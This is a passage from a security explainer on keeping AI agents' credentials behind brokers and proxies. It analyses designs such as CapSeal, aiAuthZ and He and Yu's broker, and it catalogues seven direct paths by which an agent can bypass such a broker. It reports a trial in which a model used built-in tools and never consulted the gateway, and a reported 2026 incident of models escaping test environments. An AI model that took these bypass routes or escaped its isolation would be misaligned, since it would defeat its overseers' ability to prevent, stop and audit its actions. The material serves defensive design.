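| Agent to broker | The handle, the bug report and model settings, a sequence number, a single-use random value and a timestamp |
| Broker to service | A POST request to the approved address, with the same body and the API key in a header |
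| Service to broker | The summary, or an error message |
| Broker to agent | The same response, with any credential removed |

Before contacting the service, the broker carries out the session and replay checks described above. The web executor then compares the method, host and path with the capability, limits the size of the body, and allows only headers on an approved list. It also rejects any authorisation header from the agent, because that header might substitute a different account. Finally, it checks the body against the schema.

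Jin and colleagues are inconsistent about when the key is added to the request. In one passage, the executor adds the key and then checks the schema. In another, a request that fails the schema check is refused before the key is used. Either way, a malformed request never reaches the service, but checking first is safer because the broker never combines the key with a request it will reject.

If a planted instruction changes the request's path to one that deletes stored files, the broker rejects the request. But if the instruction adds confidential text to the bug report, the broker allows the request because it still fits the schema.

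Removing credentials from the response matters because a service may repeat part of a request in its error message. But a filter that looks for the exact key might miss a version the service has encoded differently.

### Why CapSeal runs remote commands itself

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it. The user's computer proves its identity by signing a challenge with a private key. Many developers use a program called an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents), which holds the key and produces signatures on request. With forwarding, programs on a remote machine can also request signatures from it.

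Giving an AI agent access to such a signing service would keep the private key secret. But anyone who can get signatures from the service can log in to any machine that accepts the key, and the service does not receive the commands sent after login. Jin and colleagues add that restrictions on forwarding are hard to enforce, because the signing service would need to track the state of each connection.

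CapSeal's broker therefore logs in and runs the command itself. The capability specifies the remote machine, the user account, how the command must begin and the maximum number of arguments. In the sample request, the agent may supply up to three arguments and receive up to 2,048 bytes of output. The broker also compares the remote machine's public key with one stored in the capability, so an attacker cannot redirect the command to another machine under the same name. The sample contains only the key type, `ssh-ed25519`, but a real capability would need the key or its fingerprint.

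Developers would have to change any tools that rely on forwarding. Jin and colleagues accept this drawback because a forwarded connection would let the agent use the key for purposes the broker never checked.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table has two rows for credentials that the agent holds or can obtain directly, because binding a token to hardware changes the answers considerably.

| Arrangement | Can code under the agent's influence read the secret? | Can anyone use the credential without the broker? | How narrowly does it constrain each request? |
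|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token, as HashiCorp proposes | Yes | Yes, until it expires | By the permissions in the token |
| Hardware-held key, as Ganesan proposes | Not the key, though it may see a short-lived token | The agent can, within its mandate. A copied token fails without the key. | By service and action, with human approval for some actions |
| Secret given to a program, as in the 1Password integration | Yes, once the user unlocks the file | Yes | Not at all after the program reads the secret |
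| Proxy that adds the key, as Infisical built | No, if the proxy is isolated and substitution is properly limited | Not unless another copy exists | By host and path, and in Agent Vault also by method |
| Connector, as Kenney and colleagues describe | No, if the vault is isolated | Not unless another copy exists | By host, and by the credential's own permissions |
| Typed executor, as Jin and colleagues built | No, unless an attacker controls the computer | Not unless another copy exists | By method, host, path and body, or by machine, account and command |

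The proxy, the connector and the typed executor usually hold ordinary bearer keys, so any copy left in an old configuration file still works without the broker.

### Should the agent hold a short-lived token?

Infisical and HashiCorp disagree about whether an agent should hold any credentials for outside services, and each sells a product that matches its position. Infisical's launch post, *Agent Proxy*, argues that current agents cannot be trusted with secrets because almost anything they read could contain text planted by an attacker. It adds that even without an attacker, most organisations don't want agents sending credentials to model providers. Kenney et al. and Jin et al. also want reusable credentials kept out of the agent.

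HashiCorp accepts that an agent may hold a token if the token's permissions cover only a single request or workflow. The service that checks the token can then enforce those limits without a separate token exchange. Ganesan criticises proxies because, although they keep a secret out of the model's context, the secret behind the proxy is still a bearer token that a thief could use.

Giving a credential a short lifetime does little against an agent that an attacker already influences, since a few minutes is enough to delete a repository. Narrowing its scope helps more, but only if the target service offers permissions that narrow, which the cloud service in the earlier firewall example might not have done.

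Giving an agent a short-lived token seems reasonable when the target service can enforce the token's exact limits and the worst possible use of the token would be tolerable. A token that can only read one public repository for ten minutes meets both conditions. Tokens that can change production systems usually fail at least one, so a broker should hold them.

The agent still has to prove its identity to the broker. Infisical's design combines the two approaches by giving the agent a short-lived token that only grants access to the proxy. The token cannot be used to read the real secrets, and by default the proxy rechecks the agent's permissions every 60 seconds. Someone who stole the token and could reach the proxy could still send requests through it to the same services, so Infisical recommends making the proxy reachable only from the agents' machines. Agent Vault also lets the operator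 create a session that never expires, which would make its token a standing credential for the broker. CapSeal avoids the token by relying on the operating system to identify the caller, but this works only when the agent and the broker run on the same computer.

The broker's own credential for the target can be short-lived too, as in He and Yu's system, so an attacker who later finds a copy in the broker's logs gains little.

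### Gateways that only return a verdict

Some security products examine an agent's proposed action and return only "allow" or "deny". These products are not execution brokers, because another program must still hold the credential and carry out the action.

The CapSeal broker can ask an outside policy engine whether to allow an action, deny it or require additional approval. If the engine does not answer in time, CapSeal refuses the request. The engine needs no secret. CapSeal can enforce the engine's decision because it holds the key and acts only after receiving approval.

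If the agent had its own key and the same engine answered it directly, a hijacked agent could send requests without asking the engine, just as an agent with a standing credential could bypass the gateway in He and Yu's firewall example. The hijacked agent could also get approval for a harmless request and then send a different one.

Product names do not reliably identify execution brokers. Kromhout van der Meer and Menke describe another 1Password product, Credential Broker, which authenticates whoever asks for a credential and then gives them the credential, as an ordinary secrets vault does. An execution broker could use Credential Broker to fetch a credential and then make the service request itself.

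## What makes a mediated boundary exclusive?

A mediated boundary is a point where a program checks requests before they can take effect. A broker that checks every request it receives is such a boundary, but the boundary is exclusive only if the agent cannot affect the target by any other route. The agent may have another route even if the broker keeps its credential secret.

A boundary is exclusive only for particular effects. In the cloud system that He and Yu built, agents keep read-only access so that they can collect evidence for their proposals, and only changes have to go through the broker. The boundary there can be exclusive for changes but not for reading, so a hijacked agent could leak anything it can read. Once the operator has decided which effects to protect, the boundary is exclusive only if the target accepts nothing that the agent holds or can obtain as authority for those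 effects.

The agent may still hold a ticket to the broker, which is a credential that only the broker accepts. CapSeal's handles and the tokens for Infisical's proxy are tickets. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes another example. An agent working for an employee first gets a token for its own application, then exchanges it for one addressed to the company's gateway, which names both the employee and the agent. The new token is only a ticket if the services behind the gateway reject it. If any of them accept all tokens from the company's sign-on system without checking that the token was addressed to them, the agent can bypass the gateway and use its token there directly.

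An exclusive boundary must also cover authority that an agent acquires while it works. For example, an agent that rents a server would normally receive a login key from the provider. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires every registered acquisition, provider output and protected effect to pass through a broker, so the new key would reach the broker first. The paper lists this as an assumption that the operator must make true.

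### Three requirements

Suppose an agent changes a target without using the broker. Either the target demanded proof of authority or it did not. If it did, the agent must have presented a credential that the target accepts, belonging either to the broker or to someone else. Ruling out all of these possibilities gives three requirements:

1. The agent has no usable credential. It neither holds nor can obtain the broker's key or any other credential that the target accepts.
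2. The target refuses every identity outside the broker's path.
3. No unauthenticated route has the same effect.

The target's owner can list the identities that the target accepts and include only the broker. A forgotten personal token in an old configuration file then does no harm, even if the agent finds it. This restriction is needed even when the operator tries to keep credentials away from the agent, because nobody can list everything that an agent might find on a disk or receive in a message. The operator still has to keep credentials away from the agent, because the list does not help if the agent steals the broker's own key.

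*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway that takes over authentication for the tool servers behind it and makes them reachable only through channels it manages. The design depends heavily on this restriction, because a tool server that leaves authentication to the gateway may accept requests from anyone who can reach it directly.

Kodathala ranks several ways to stop an agent from bypassing the aiAuthZ gateway, which governs only the tools that the operator routes through it. One is to put the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway, with no access to the host computer's files. Kodathala considers a credential broker stronger, because the credentials exist only on the gateway, which adds them to a call after authorising it. The ranking makes sense for services that require a credential, but if an internal database accepts any connection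 from the company network, only the network restriction keeps the agent out.

Unauthenticated routes are easy to miss because they may not resemble the operation that the broker protects. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) defines two actions as effect-equivalent if they have the same effects on the outside world, however different they look. An email, a web request, a browser session, a shell command and a message to another agent can all send out the same data. A broker that controls only the email tool leaves the other four open. In the bug report example, a code host might require a token to create an issue through its programming interface but also create one from any email sent to the project's public address. The agent could then file issues in that project without a credential.

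### The overlap between credential and policy

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) formalize this condition in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. Their system is a proxy between an agent's tools and the services behind them. It can refuse a call, hold it for approval, narrow it, or filter the response. The credential for the service stays with the proxy.

For each call, the proxy works out a policy plan, written Π. The plan contains the decision to permit, deny or hold the call, the request in the form that the proxy will send, and the rules for filtering the response. T(Π) is the set of exchanges that the plan allows, where an exchange includes both the action on the service and the data that may come back to the agent. T(C) is the set of exchanges that the credential C allows. Under complete mediation, every exchange t that takes place satisfies

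t ∈ T(C) ∩ T(Π)

Both the credential and the plan must allow an action. The service refuses any request from the proxy that exceeds the credential's permissions, and the agent cannot act outside the plan because only the proxy can use the credential.

Suppose C can read all forty projects in a company's issue tracker, and the plan lets this agent read one of them without the field that contains customers' names. The overlap is that one project without the names. Now suppose the agent also has a copy of C. It can call the tracker directly, and the proxy never computes a plan for that call. The tracker checks only the credential, so the agent can read all forty projects, including the names. Its total reach is

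(T(C) ∩ T(Π)) ∪ T(C) = T(C)

The proxy still enforces the policy on every call that reaches it, but a stricter policy would no longer reduce what the agent can do.

The same reasoning applies to other routes. If the agent has a different credential D, it can reach everything in T(D) in addition to the overlap. If the service allows some exchanges without any credential, the agent can reach those too. The three requirements ensure that none of these extra sets contains a protected effect.

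A copy of C would be harmless if T(C) were no larger than T(Π), and giving agents narrow, short-lived tokens is meant to achieve this. But a token's permissions may not be able to express a plan that can change from one call to the next and specify individual fields in the response.

The guarantees that Millstone and colleagues give require the proxy to handle the complete request and response on every supported path, and they don't cover paths that avoid the proxy. The platform must also identify the agent by something other than the call's arguments, because the proxy uses the identity to choose the agent's policy. An agent that could pass as unregistered would escape its own restrictions and get the broader permissions that the data's owner set for everyone.

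A carefully built proxy may still not cover all of the protocol it serves. The published prototype handles complete web requests and responses, but streamed responses need separate controls. So do several other features of the Model Context Protocol, such as requests for resources and prompts.

### One firewall change through the Sovereign Execution Broker

In one example of a mediated action with a cooperating target, He and Yu's broker receives a certificate from the approval gateway and a request from the program around the agent.

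The certificate contains an identifier, the approved contract, the network evidence that the gateway relied on, a validity period, the policy version, a revocation number, a single-use number, the issuer's name and a signature. The contract specifies the operation, the target, the parameters, any further limits and a risk level. The request repeats the identifier, the single-use number, the operation, the target and the parameters, and adds the caller and the time.

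In the firewall example, the agent wants to open port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, to 10.0.0.0/16, which is the range of 65,536 internal addresses beginning with 10.0. The broker acts only if all eight checks succeed:

| Check | What the broker compares | How the firewall request could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The gateway's signature with the certificate's contents | Someone has changed port 443 to port 22 in the certificate |
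| Match | The request with the certificate's identifier, single-use number and contract | The request would open the port to the whole internet |
| Time | The time of the request with the validity period | The agent has waited too long |
| Policy | The certificate's policy version with the current one | The company has adopted new firewall rules |
| Revocation | The certificate's revocation number with the current one | The security team has raised the number during an incident |
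| Drift | The network's current state with its state at approval | The company has shut down the subnet |
| Replay | The identifier and single-use number with those already reserved | The broker has already acted on this certificate |
| Scope | The contract's limits with what the platform or the broker's proxy can enforce | Nothing can check the port before the change takes effect |

The whole system shares one revocation number, so raising it invalidates every outstanding certificate at once. Agents with legitimate requests then have to apply again, but the broker does not need to keep a long list of cancelled certificates.

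Before obtaining a credential, the broker reserves the certificate's identifier and single-use number in a database table that does not allow duplicates. If two copies of a request arrive together, the database accepts one reservation and rejects the other. If the broker recorded the number only after the firewall change, both copies could pass the replay check. The reservation stands even if the change fails, so the agent then needs a new certificate unless the broker can prove that it never attempted the change.

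The broker next asks Amazon Web Services (AWS) for a temporary identity, called a session. The session permits one operation, `ec2:AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`, on the approved firewall group, and carries tags with the certificate's identifier and single-use number. It lasts 900 seconds, the shortest AWS allows, whereas the broker's Kubernetes tokens last 60 seconds. The request then goes through the broker's proxy to AWS, and the broker signs a record of the outcome.

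The request names its caller, but none of the eight checks He and Yu define uses that name, and the certificate does not identify the agent it is for. An agent that obtained another agent's certificate could therefore have the approved change made, but only once and only as approved. The certificate is a bearer credential for the broker, and a thief gains far less from it than from a key to the cloud account.

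### Making the target refuse everyone else

None of these checks runs if the agent calls AWS directly. The cloud account itself has to reject the call, and He and Yu describe the settings for this on two platforms.

On AWS, service control policies limit what identities across the company's accounts can do. These policies deny high-risk changes unless the caller is the broker's role or a broker-created session tagged with the certificate's identifier, single-use number, issuer and risk level. Each agent's role also has a permission boundary, which caps the role's permissions and excludes changes to production. The agent can submit proposals and read evidence, but only the broker's role can switch to the roles that make changes.

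The permission boundary limits the agent's own role, and the company-wide policies also cover other identities, such as a developer's account whose key the agent has found. But those policies deny only changes classified as high-risk. A company might restrict opening a port but forget to restrict moving a server into a firewall group where that port is already open. Moving the server exposes it just as much, which is the effect-equivalence problem Zheng and Yang describe.

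On Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers across many machines, only the broker's account can create, update, patch or delete protected resources. The agents' accounts can only submit proposals and observe. An admission webhook, a program that reviews changes before they take effect, rejects any change to a protected resource unless the resource's annotations match a reserved single-use number and a valid certificate in the broker's records. Annotations are text that an agent with read access to the resource may be able to copy, so the webhook adds to the account permissions but cannot replace them.

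### When the platform cannot enforce a parameter

AWS's rules may not be able to limit parameters such as the port and address range, so He and Yu's broker uses a proxy to check them. The broker accepts such a limit only if the platform can enforce it or the request must pass through a proxy or admission check that the broker controls. Otherwise, the broker refuses the request before creating a credential, even though the gateway approved it.

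The proxy in the firewall example is useful only if nobody can use the temporary session without it. Where AWS cannot limit these parameters, someone who copied the session and called AWS directly could open port 22, used for remote logins, to the whole internet. The session's tags would not stop this, because the copy has the same tags.

AWS can restrict the network endpoint from which a caller may act. This restriction would keep the session behind the proxy only if the agent cannot use the same endpoint, so a separate control must reserve that endpoint for the proxy.

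### What Theorem 1 proves

He and Yu's main security claim, Theorem 1, is that an untrusted agent cannot change production systems except as a certificate allows. The certificate must be valid, unexpired, unrevoked and unused. The requested change must match it, the state of the target must have stayed within the approved limits, and the platform or a mandatory proxy must be able to enforce the required scope. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

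- No agent, and no program wrapped around one, has a standing credential for production changes.
- The target accepts production changes only from the broker's role and from sessions that the broker creates after checking a certificate.
- The broker, the gateway's signing key, the revocation service, the broker's records and the platform's access control are trustworthy.
- The platform or a mandatory proxy can enforce every limit that the broker treats as enforceable.
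- Identities for emergency access are separate from the agents and share no credentials with them.

The proof assumes an agent has caused a forbidden change and looks for a contradiction in each of five cases. Four concern requests that reach the broker: a missing or reused certificate, an expired or revoked one, a mismatch or excessive drift, and a limit that nothing can enforce. In each of these four cases, a check fails and the broker creates no session. They depend on the broker's own logic, which a reviewer can examine.

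In the remaining case, the agent bypasses the broker and calls the target directly. He and Yu conclude that the target rejects the call because the agent has no standing credential and the target accepts changes only from the broker's role and sessions. The theorem already assumes both conditions, so the conclusion is valid but does little more than restate them.

Suppose a company has forgotten an old deployment role that can still change the firewall, and the agent finds its key. AWS accepts the agent's call and the port opens without a certificate. Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the forgotten role violates the theorem's assumption about the target.

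The theorem is still useful because if the target refuses other identities, an operator can rely on the certificate rules for every change an agent makes, without predicting how the agent will behave. The operator instead needs to know how a cloud account is configured, which people can inspect. But the proof doesn't show how any particular account is configured, and none of the attacks in He and Yu's published tests was a direct call under another identity.

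The assumption about standing credentials also doesn't cover temporary sessions, which the target accepts. An agent with a copy of a session could repeat the approved change for up to 15 minutes, perhaps after an administrator had reversed it or the security team had raised the revocation number, because the broker checks for reuse and revocation only before it creates the session. Trusting the broker presumably includes trusting it to keep its sessions secret, but an operator would do well to treat that as a separate requirement.

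Other formal guarantees for agents depend on the same condition. The companion paper on the approval gateway, *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), also begins its proof by assuming that the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker, so neither paper supplies the evidence the other needs for that assumption. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states the condition more plainly, as an obligation on whoever deploys the system. The deployer must ensure that every relevant event reaches the monitor before it happens, and that events the monitor denies do not happen. The guarantee does not cover anything that bypasses the monitor.

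*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) bases permission on the history of a request instead of on who holds a key. The same agent with the same token may write to a file in one task but not in another, depending on what the original request allowed. Within a valid history, a confused deputy cannot add its own authority to the request. Excluding effects that the request causes outside that history also requires complete mediation and a way to trace effects back to the request that caused them, so this approach still needs an exclusive boundary.

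### Isolating the agent as well as the credential

An operator can also place the restriction on the agent, as in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026). The agent runs in a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the credentials and carries out the agent's tool calls. Each call must come with a mathematical proof that it respects an agreed contract, and the Airlock runs the call only if a small proof checker accepts the proof. In the paper's main example, an agent arranging a family's trip may commit at most 2,000 euros and may send the passport only to the consulate.

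Their isolation condition says that the agent acts on the system only through calls that the Airlock selects from its requests. The agent here includes the model, the code that drives it and every process that either of them starts. The condition has three parts:

- Nothing else the agent does can change the outside world, the contract's records or a running tool. This covers files, network connections, shared memory and messages to other programs.
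- A running tool receives nothing from the agent except the input fixed at the start of the call.
- What happens during the call depends on the world, the records, the tool's own state and that input, and not on what the agent is computing at the time.

Credential isolation alone does not guarantee the last two. Suppose a payment tool reads the recipient's account number from a file that the agent can edit. The agent could submit a legitimate payment, wait for the Airlock to accept the proof, and change the number before the tool reads it. The money would then go to an account that the Airlock had not checked, even though the agent never touched the payment credential and the payment went through the broker.

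The proof for each call relies on a model of everything the tool might do. If the agent can act independently while the tool runs, the model must also include the agent's actions, which differ from one agent to another. Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this by using "reference executions", in which the same tool runs with the same input while all the agent's processes are stopped. Other people and outside services remain active. Under isolation, anything that can happen during a call with the agent present can also happen in a reference execution. Developers can therefore study a tool without any agent and apply the result to every agent, including a malicious one.

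This lets Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's protections hold from its start until it closes, whatever the agent requests. They also assume, among other things, that the proof checker is sound and that the contract's records describe the world correctly, so the result is conditional, like Theorem 1. A computer-checked proof cannot establish that a particular sandbox has no forgotten network connection.

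The travel budget shows what goes wrong without isolation. Suppose the Airlock's ledger shows 900 euros in commitments, and the agent uses a copy of the payment details to spend another 1,500 directly. The real total is 2,400 euros, but the ledger still shows 900. If the agent then asks to book a hotel for 260 euros, it can correctly prove that the recorded total will be 1,160, and the Airlock will accept. The direct payment broke the limit and also made the Airlock's later decisions wrong. The overlap of T(C) and T(Π) does not reveal this second problem, because it describes one call at a time.

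Having the ledger detect direct payments would not solve the problem. If the tool's model leaves out these payments, the proofs rest on a false description of the tool. If the model includes them, the agent might overspend during any call, so no valid proof can show that a call is safe. The Airlock would then refuse every call, so no approved call could overspend the budget, but the agent could not do its job.

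Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container or lightweight virtual machine without access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. The sandbox's only network route, if the contract allows one, is to the model provider. This exception needs care because some providers run tools on their own servers, as Anthropic does with web search. If such a tool could send messages or make purchases, the agent could use it to bypass the Airlock.

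Isolation is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything any agent could do there and none of it can break the contract. For instance, direct access to a public train timetable would not threaten the travel budget. The operator has to establish this from the service's limits and cannot count on the agent to behave well.

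Isolating the agent also does not stop other people from using the same account. Ciliberto and colleagues address this through custody, which applies complete mediation to the resource. Only the Airlock can issue payment instructions, and it records each one before sending it because the payment provider may charge the account before any confirmation returns. The provider must reject instructions from everyone else, which is much the same cooperation that He and Yu need from a cloud platform. A single-use virtual card with a spending limit could meet this condition, but an ordinary card whose number the family has already given to several shops could not, however well the Airlock protects its own copy.

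## Why does one direct path undermine the whole claim?

Suppose a company's policy lets an agent perform five operations on a code host through the broker, including opening an issue and reading a file. Months earlier, a developer left a token for the same code host in a configuration file on the agent's machine. The token permits opening an issue, reading a file, and ten other operations that the policy doesn't allow.

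The agent can now perform 5 + 12 − 2 = 15 operations. Ten of them are outside the policy, and the agent can perform all twelve of the token's operations without the broker recording them.

A stricter policy would hardly change this. If the company withdraws the two shared operations, the broker offers only three, but the token still permits twelve, so the total stays at 15. If the company withdraws all five, twelve remain. Cancelling the token leaves only the five operations the company intended.

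The count also understates the problem, because the direct path bypasses the broker's limits even on operations that both routes allow. The broker might let the agent open issues in only one repository, at most ten an hour. Using the token directly, the agent can open them in every repository the token covers, as fast as the code host accepts them.

### Prevention, revocation and the log

The broker would refuse a request to delete a repository, but an agent that uses the token never sends the broker that request. The company can therefore no longer prevent any of the ten operations outside its policy.

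The company has also lost most of its ability to stop the agent in an emergency. If it suspects that an attacker controls the agent, it can end the agent's session at the broker, but the agent then loses only the three operations that required the broker and keeps the other twelve. To stop those, someone would have to remember that the token exists and cancel it.

A direct path also makes the broker's log less useful. Suppose a repository disappears and the log shows no deletion. If the broker is the agent's only route to the repository, an investigator can conclude that the agent did not delete it. But if the forgotten token is on the machine, the agent could have used it to delete the repository without leaving an entry in the log, so the investigator can't rule the agent out. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, explains that an activity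 log covers only what crosses the mediated boundary and advises operators to state the gaps.

Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help detect actions that bypass the gateway. In Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway, each log entry includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who edits or deletes an entry breaks the chain. But an action that never reached the gateway was never logged, so the chain stays intact. The code host's own log might show the action, but probably under the name of the developer who created the token.

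### Seven kinds of direct path

A forgotten token is only one kind of direct path. The others need different repairs:

| Direct path | How it avoids the broker's control | What the defender must close |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping built-in tools | The agent's own shell, file or web tool does the same job as a brokered tool | The built-in tools that overlap |
| Leftover credentials | An old token still works | The token itself, by cancelling it at the target |
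| The host's cloud identity | The cloud platform gives programs on the machine permissions of their own | The machine's permissions on the target |
| Open egress | The agent can connect to outside services directly | Every outgoing connection except the one to the broker |
| Logged-in user sessions | A browser or command-line program is already signed in as a person | The agent's access to that person's sessions |
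| Calls that create or return credentials | The broker permits a call that gives the agent a new credential | Those calls, or the agent's access to the new credential |
| Access to the broker's settings | The agent can change the rules that the broker applies | The agent's ability to change them |

Several of these paths can work together. DataRobot, which sells AI software, warns in *Credentials should never reach the model* that general network access makes the broker optional. With it, an agent can bring its own token, or fetch one, and call the service directly.

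An agent can still use its host's cloud identity after all keys have been deleted from files. A cloud platform can give a virtual machine an identity that lets programs on it use other cloud services without a stored key. A scan for secrets may find nothing on such a machine, even though the agent can use all of the machine's permissions.

The target cannot always refuse every identity outside the broker's path. A code host can refuse an old deployment account, but it must still accept the developers who use it. If the agent runs on a developer's laptop and can use her signed-in browser, the code host cannot easily distinguish the agent's actions from hers. The defender then has to keep the agent away from the session, for example by running the agent on a separate machine where nobody has signed in.

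A permitted call can also create a direct path, even if the broker's own key stays secret. For example, the broker might allow an agent to administer a project, and one of the permitted operations might issue a new access token. A filter that removes the broker's known keys from responses would miss the new token, so the broker has to refuse such operations or keep the token for itself.

An agent that can change the broker's settings does not need to bypass it. The broker still checks every request, but against rules the agent has rewritten. This breaks Anderson's requirement that nothing the mechanism controls can tamper with it. Kodathala's gateway keeps its policy in a database on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for that machine.

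### The gateway that the model never consulted

Kodathala designed aiAuthZ to check, before a tool call runs, who is asking and whether that person may do what the call does. Each user signs every message with their own secret key, which the gateway also holds. The signature covers the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use random value, and the time. By default, the gateway accepts a message only if its time falls within a 300-second window.

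The first verified message ties the session to its sender, and every later tool call must cite the sender's most recent verified message. Someone else may write that the agent's owner has approved an action, but that doesn't change whose key signed the message. The gateway then checks whether the sender's role permits the tool. It also checks arguments such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and applies a rate limit.

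By default, the gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's own program makes the call. With an optional component, the gateway acts as an execution broker: once a call is permitted, the component adds the credential and forwards the call itself.

These checks had no effect when Kodathala tested the gateway with two agent runtimes (the programs that run a model's tool calls) and left the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala does not describe the action or give the number of runs, so the trial shows that this bypass can happen but not how often.

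The model had more than one tool for the same job, and only some of them went through the gateway, so it did not need to defeat the gateway. The same failure could occur with a well-behaved model and no attacker.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026), a paper on the controls in agent frameworks, explains why developers can miss such a gap. Suppose a developer wraps each tool in code that consults the gateway first. If she forgets one, it works normally but skips the check, so she has no reason to notice. If the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the gateway, the forgotten tool can't bypass the gateway. It fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service, so she knows it needs fixing.

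### Three remedies for the bypass

Kodathala proposes three remedies. The weakest is a conformance checker, which reads the configuration files of common runtimes and reports an error if it finds the gateway alongside overlapping built-in tools. The locked-down network described earlier is stronger, and the credential broker is the strongest.

The conformance checker passed a locked-down configuration and rejected one that left overlapping tools enabled. Kodathala advises running it automatically whenever the software changes. But it cannot block a tool call, and it looks for overlapping tools rather than forgotten tokens, so it would miss the forgotten token in the five-and-twelve example.

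Kodathala's strongest remedy, the credential broker, protects only secrets. The built-in tools in the two-runtime trial were shell, file and web tools, which may not need a credential to delete a local file or send its contents to a public website. The broker therefore might not have prevented the bypass that the trial exposed.

Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code lists container isolation, network restrictions and file-system controls as further layers of protection for high-security environments. These controls can close paths that require no credential.

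The locked-down network blocks more of the seven paths than the credential broker. An agent that can connect only to the gateway cannot use a leftover token, a cloud identity or a logged-in session on an outside service, because it cannot reach the service. It could still damage files in its own environment, put a newly issued token into a permitted message for someone else to use, or change the gateway's settings if the gateway let it.

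The advantage of the credential broker is that the agent still lacks the key if someone misconfigures the network. But an operator who uses only this remedy leaves several paths open.

Silverlock calls for controls in both the agent's program and the network that fail independently where possible. Checking tool calls achieves little if the agent can still open any network connection. But network controls can usually identify only where encrypted traffic is going, not which operation it requests. If the operator lets the agent connect directly to the code host to read documentation, a network rule based on the destination cannot stop the agent from using a leftover token to delete a repository there.

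Isolation can also fail outright. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Bypass prevention in the Hartman draft

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, arrives at similar remedies by looking at older products. Cloud access security brokers check the traffic between a company's staff and the cloud services they use, and their makers have spent more than a decade trying to stop people from going around them. Hartman draws three lessons:

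- Agents must have no direct access to real credentials, whether over the network, through their permissions or through the file system.
- The network should block direct traffic from agents to the services behind the broker, because a compromised agent will not cooperate with the broker.
- Operators should monitor the services' own logs for calls that did not come through the broker, because some attempts to bypass it may succeed.

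Hartman's document is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The IETF lists this one as an individual submission and says to cite drafts only as work in progress. This version was set to expire on 30 September 2026.

Hartman and Kodathala both consider removing credentials the most important control, and both add network restrictions. Kodathala's checker looks for an open path before the agent runs, while Hartman's monitoring looks for signs that someone has used one. In the five-and-twelve example, monitoring could reveal the forgotten token only after the agent had used it. Hartman cites no studies of the older products, so the three lessons are an experienced practitioner's advice rather than tested findings.

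The draft also conflicts with its own second lesson. In Hartman's recommended arrangement for most services, the broker issues a short-lived token and the agent uses it to call the service directly. Yet the draft lists as a threat an agent that uses a legitimately issued token to call the service directly, outside the audit trail. A network that blocked all direct calls would break the recommended arrangement.

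Hartman suggests a network checkpoint that could resolve this conflict by intercepting each outgoing call and forwarding it only if it carried a valid token from the broker. The draft's other main arrangement, a proxy that adds the real credential and forwards every request, avoids the conflict. Hartman reserves the proxy mainly for services that lack the necessary token support, partly because it adds delay and can become a bottleneck.

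Hartman concedes that bypass remains a risk on machines with broad network access, such as shared development machines without containers. Developers often run coding agents on their own machines, where the agents may inherit existing keys, so this exception could cover much of current use.

### Does a partial broker still reduce risk?

A broker that covers only some routes can still reduce risk. If a company moves nine of its ten keys from the agent's machine to a broker, the agent has nine fewer keys to print in a log or write into a program. This helps because much of the leakage that Chen and colleagues found was accidental. The broker also checks and records every call that reaches it.

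However, the risk from an attacker does not fall in proportion to the number of paths closed. If the machine in the five-and-twelve example had two forgotten tokens with the same twelve permissions, removing one would still leave the agent with 15 operations. Removing the first token would be worthwhile only because somebody might later remove the second.

A partial broker supports the claim that every call through it follows the policy, but not the stronger claim that the agent cannot act outside the policy. Kodathala makes only the narrower claim for aiAuthZ.

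Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, part of the documentation for its Hermes agent, similarly specifies that the proxy handles traffic between the agent's sandbox and model providers. The program on the host computer still calls models directly, using keys from a settings file. An operator who reads this knows that the host still has working keys and needs separate protection.

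### Does it help if the agent is unaware of the proxy?

In its April 2026 announcement of Agent Vault, a research preview, Infisical (2026) suggested that hiding the proxy from the agent adds protection. The company wrote that the agent does not know the proxy exists, so a compromised agent has "no surface to reason about, probe, or attempt to circumvent".

An agent that finds a forgotten token and uses it over an open connection can bypass the proxy without knowing the proxy exists. Hiding the proxy might discourage a deliberate search for weaknesses, but it does not revoke the token or close the connection.

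The proxy is also hard to hide. *Show HN*, Infisical's post introducing Agent Vault on the forum Hacker News, explains that a variable in the agent's environment directs its traffic to the proxy. An agent that can run shell commands can normally read such variables, and Infisical publishes the product's code and documentation. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design says that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers not knowing how it works.

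The environment variable only affects programs that read it, and some may ignore it. According to Infisical's post, a full deployment must therefore lock down the network and force all outbound traffic through Agent Vault. Even an agent that discovers the proxy then has no other way out of the network.

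## How can a claim of exclusivity be tested, and what have published tests shown?

A company may claim that its agents can act on a code host only through a broker. That covers three separate claims, and each needs its own test:

1. **The secret is not visible.** A tester searches everything the agent can read for the broker's credential.
2. **The broker refuses bad requests.** A tester sends the broker requests that break the rules and checks that it rejects them.
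3. **No other route works.** A tester tries to act on the code host without the broker and checks that nothing happens there.

A deployment with a forgotten token can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway passes all 58 tests in its suite, which cover problems such as forged signatures, reused messages and edits to the log. But the model bypassed the gateway in the trial with two agent runtimes.

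### Corvic's sixteen probes

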